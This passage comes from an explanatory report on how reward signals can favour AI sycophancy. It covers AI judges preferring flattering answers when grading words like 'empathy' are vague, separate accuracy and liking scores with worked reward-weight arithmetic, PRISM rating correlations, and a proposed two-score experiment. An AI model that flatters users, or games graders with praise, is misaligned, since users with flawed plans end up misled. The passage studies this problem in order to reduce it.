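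Vague words can also make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. While choosing values for their training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed a model 20 pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one appropriate in each pair. They asked which answer a judge who strongly prioritised a given value would prefer. The model picked the sycophantic answer in 18 of the 20 pairs for empathy and in 11 for safety. The researchers had already narrowed the list to values that seemed risky, so these numbers don't describe values in general, but they suggest that developers should test a word like "supportive" before putting it into a grading instruction.

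### Separate scores for accuracy and liking

A form could ask raters separately how accurate an answer is and how much they like it, so that they could admit to enjoying praise without having to call it correct. There is reason to separate the two questions because, in experiments on feedback, people sometimes felt better about feedback they judged less accurate.

The developer would still have to decide how to combine the scores. If accuracy has weight w and liking has weight 1 − w, the gap in reward between the praise and the correction is

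w × (accuracy gap) + (1 − w) × (liking gap)

Suppose a user likes the praise 2 points more than the correction but rates it 1 point less accurate. The correction then earns the higher reward only if accuracy has more than two-thirds of the weight, so equal weights would still reward flattery.

How much a user likes an answer may also affect its accuracy score. If half of the liking gap carried over to the accuracy score, the praise would gain a point there and the user would rate the two answers equally accurate. In PRISM, participants scored their favourite answer in each conversation on seven qualities, and the models' average scores on different qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92. The seven scores apparently reflected mostly one general impression, although part of that correlation may be real, since a better model can be both more factual and more fluent. Longer answers also seemed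 more factual to people, so an accuracy score could reward length.

People's explanations have the same weakness. When PRISM's participants said they had chosen an answer for a particular quality, they usually also rated it highly on that quality, but their explanations had little relation to the features the researchers measured. Someone who says they chose an answer because it was factual may be reporting only that it seemed factual to them.

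People in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment scored the sycophantic chatbot much higher for esteem but not for information. This is the best sign that separate questions can work with AI answers, but the participants were judging a whole conversation about a personal problem, and the researchers didn't train a model on the results.

Researchers could test a two-score form directly by randomly assigning users either to give an overall vote or to score accuracy and then liking. Accuracy should probably come first, because question order mattered in the speech experiment. Some of the users' plans should be sound, and others should contain a mistake the researchers have verified. The form works if the accuracy scores favour correction for flawed plans and praise for sound ones. If they favour criticism of both, the form has only made raters harsher.
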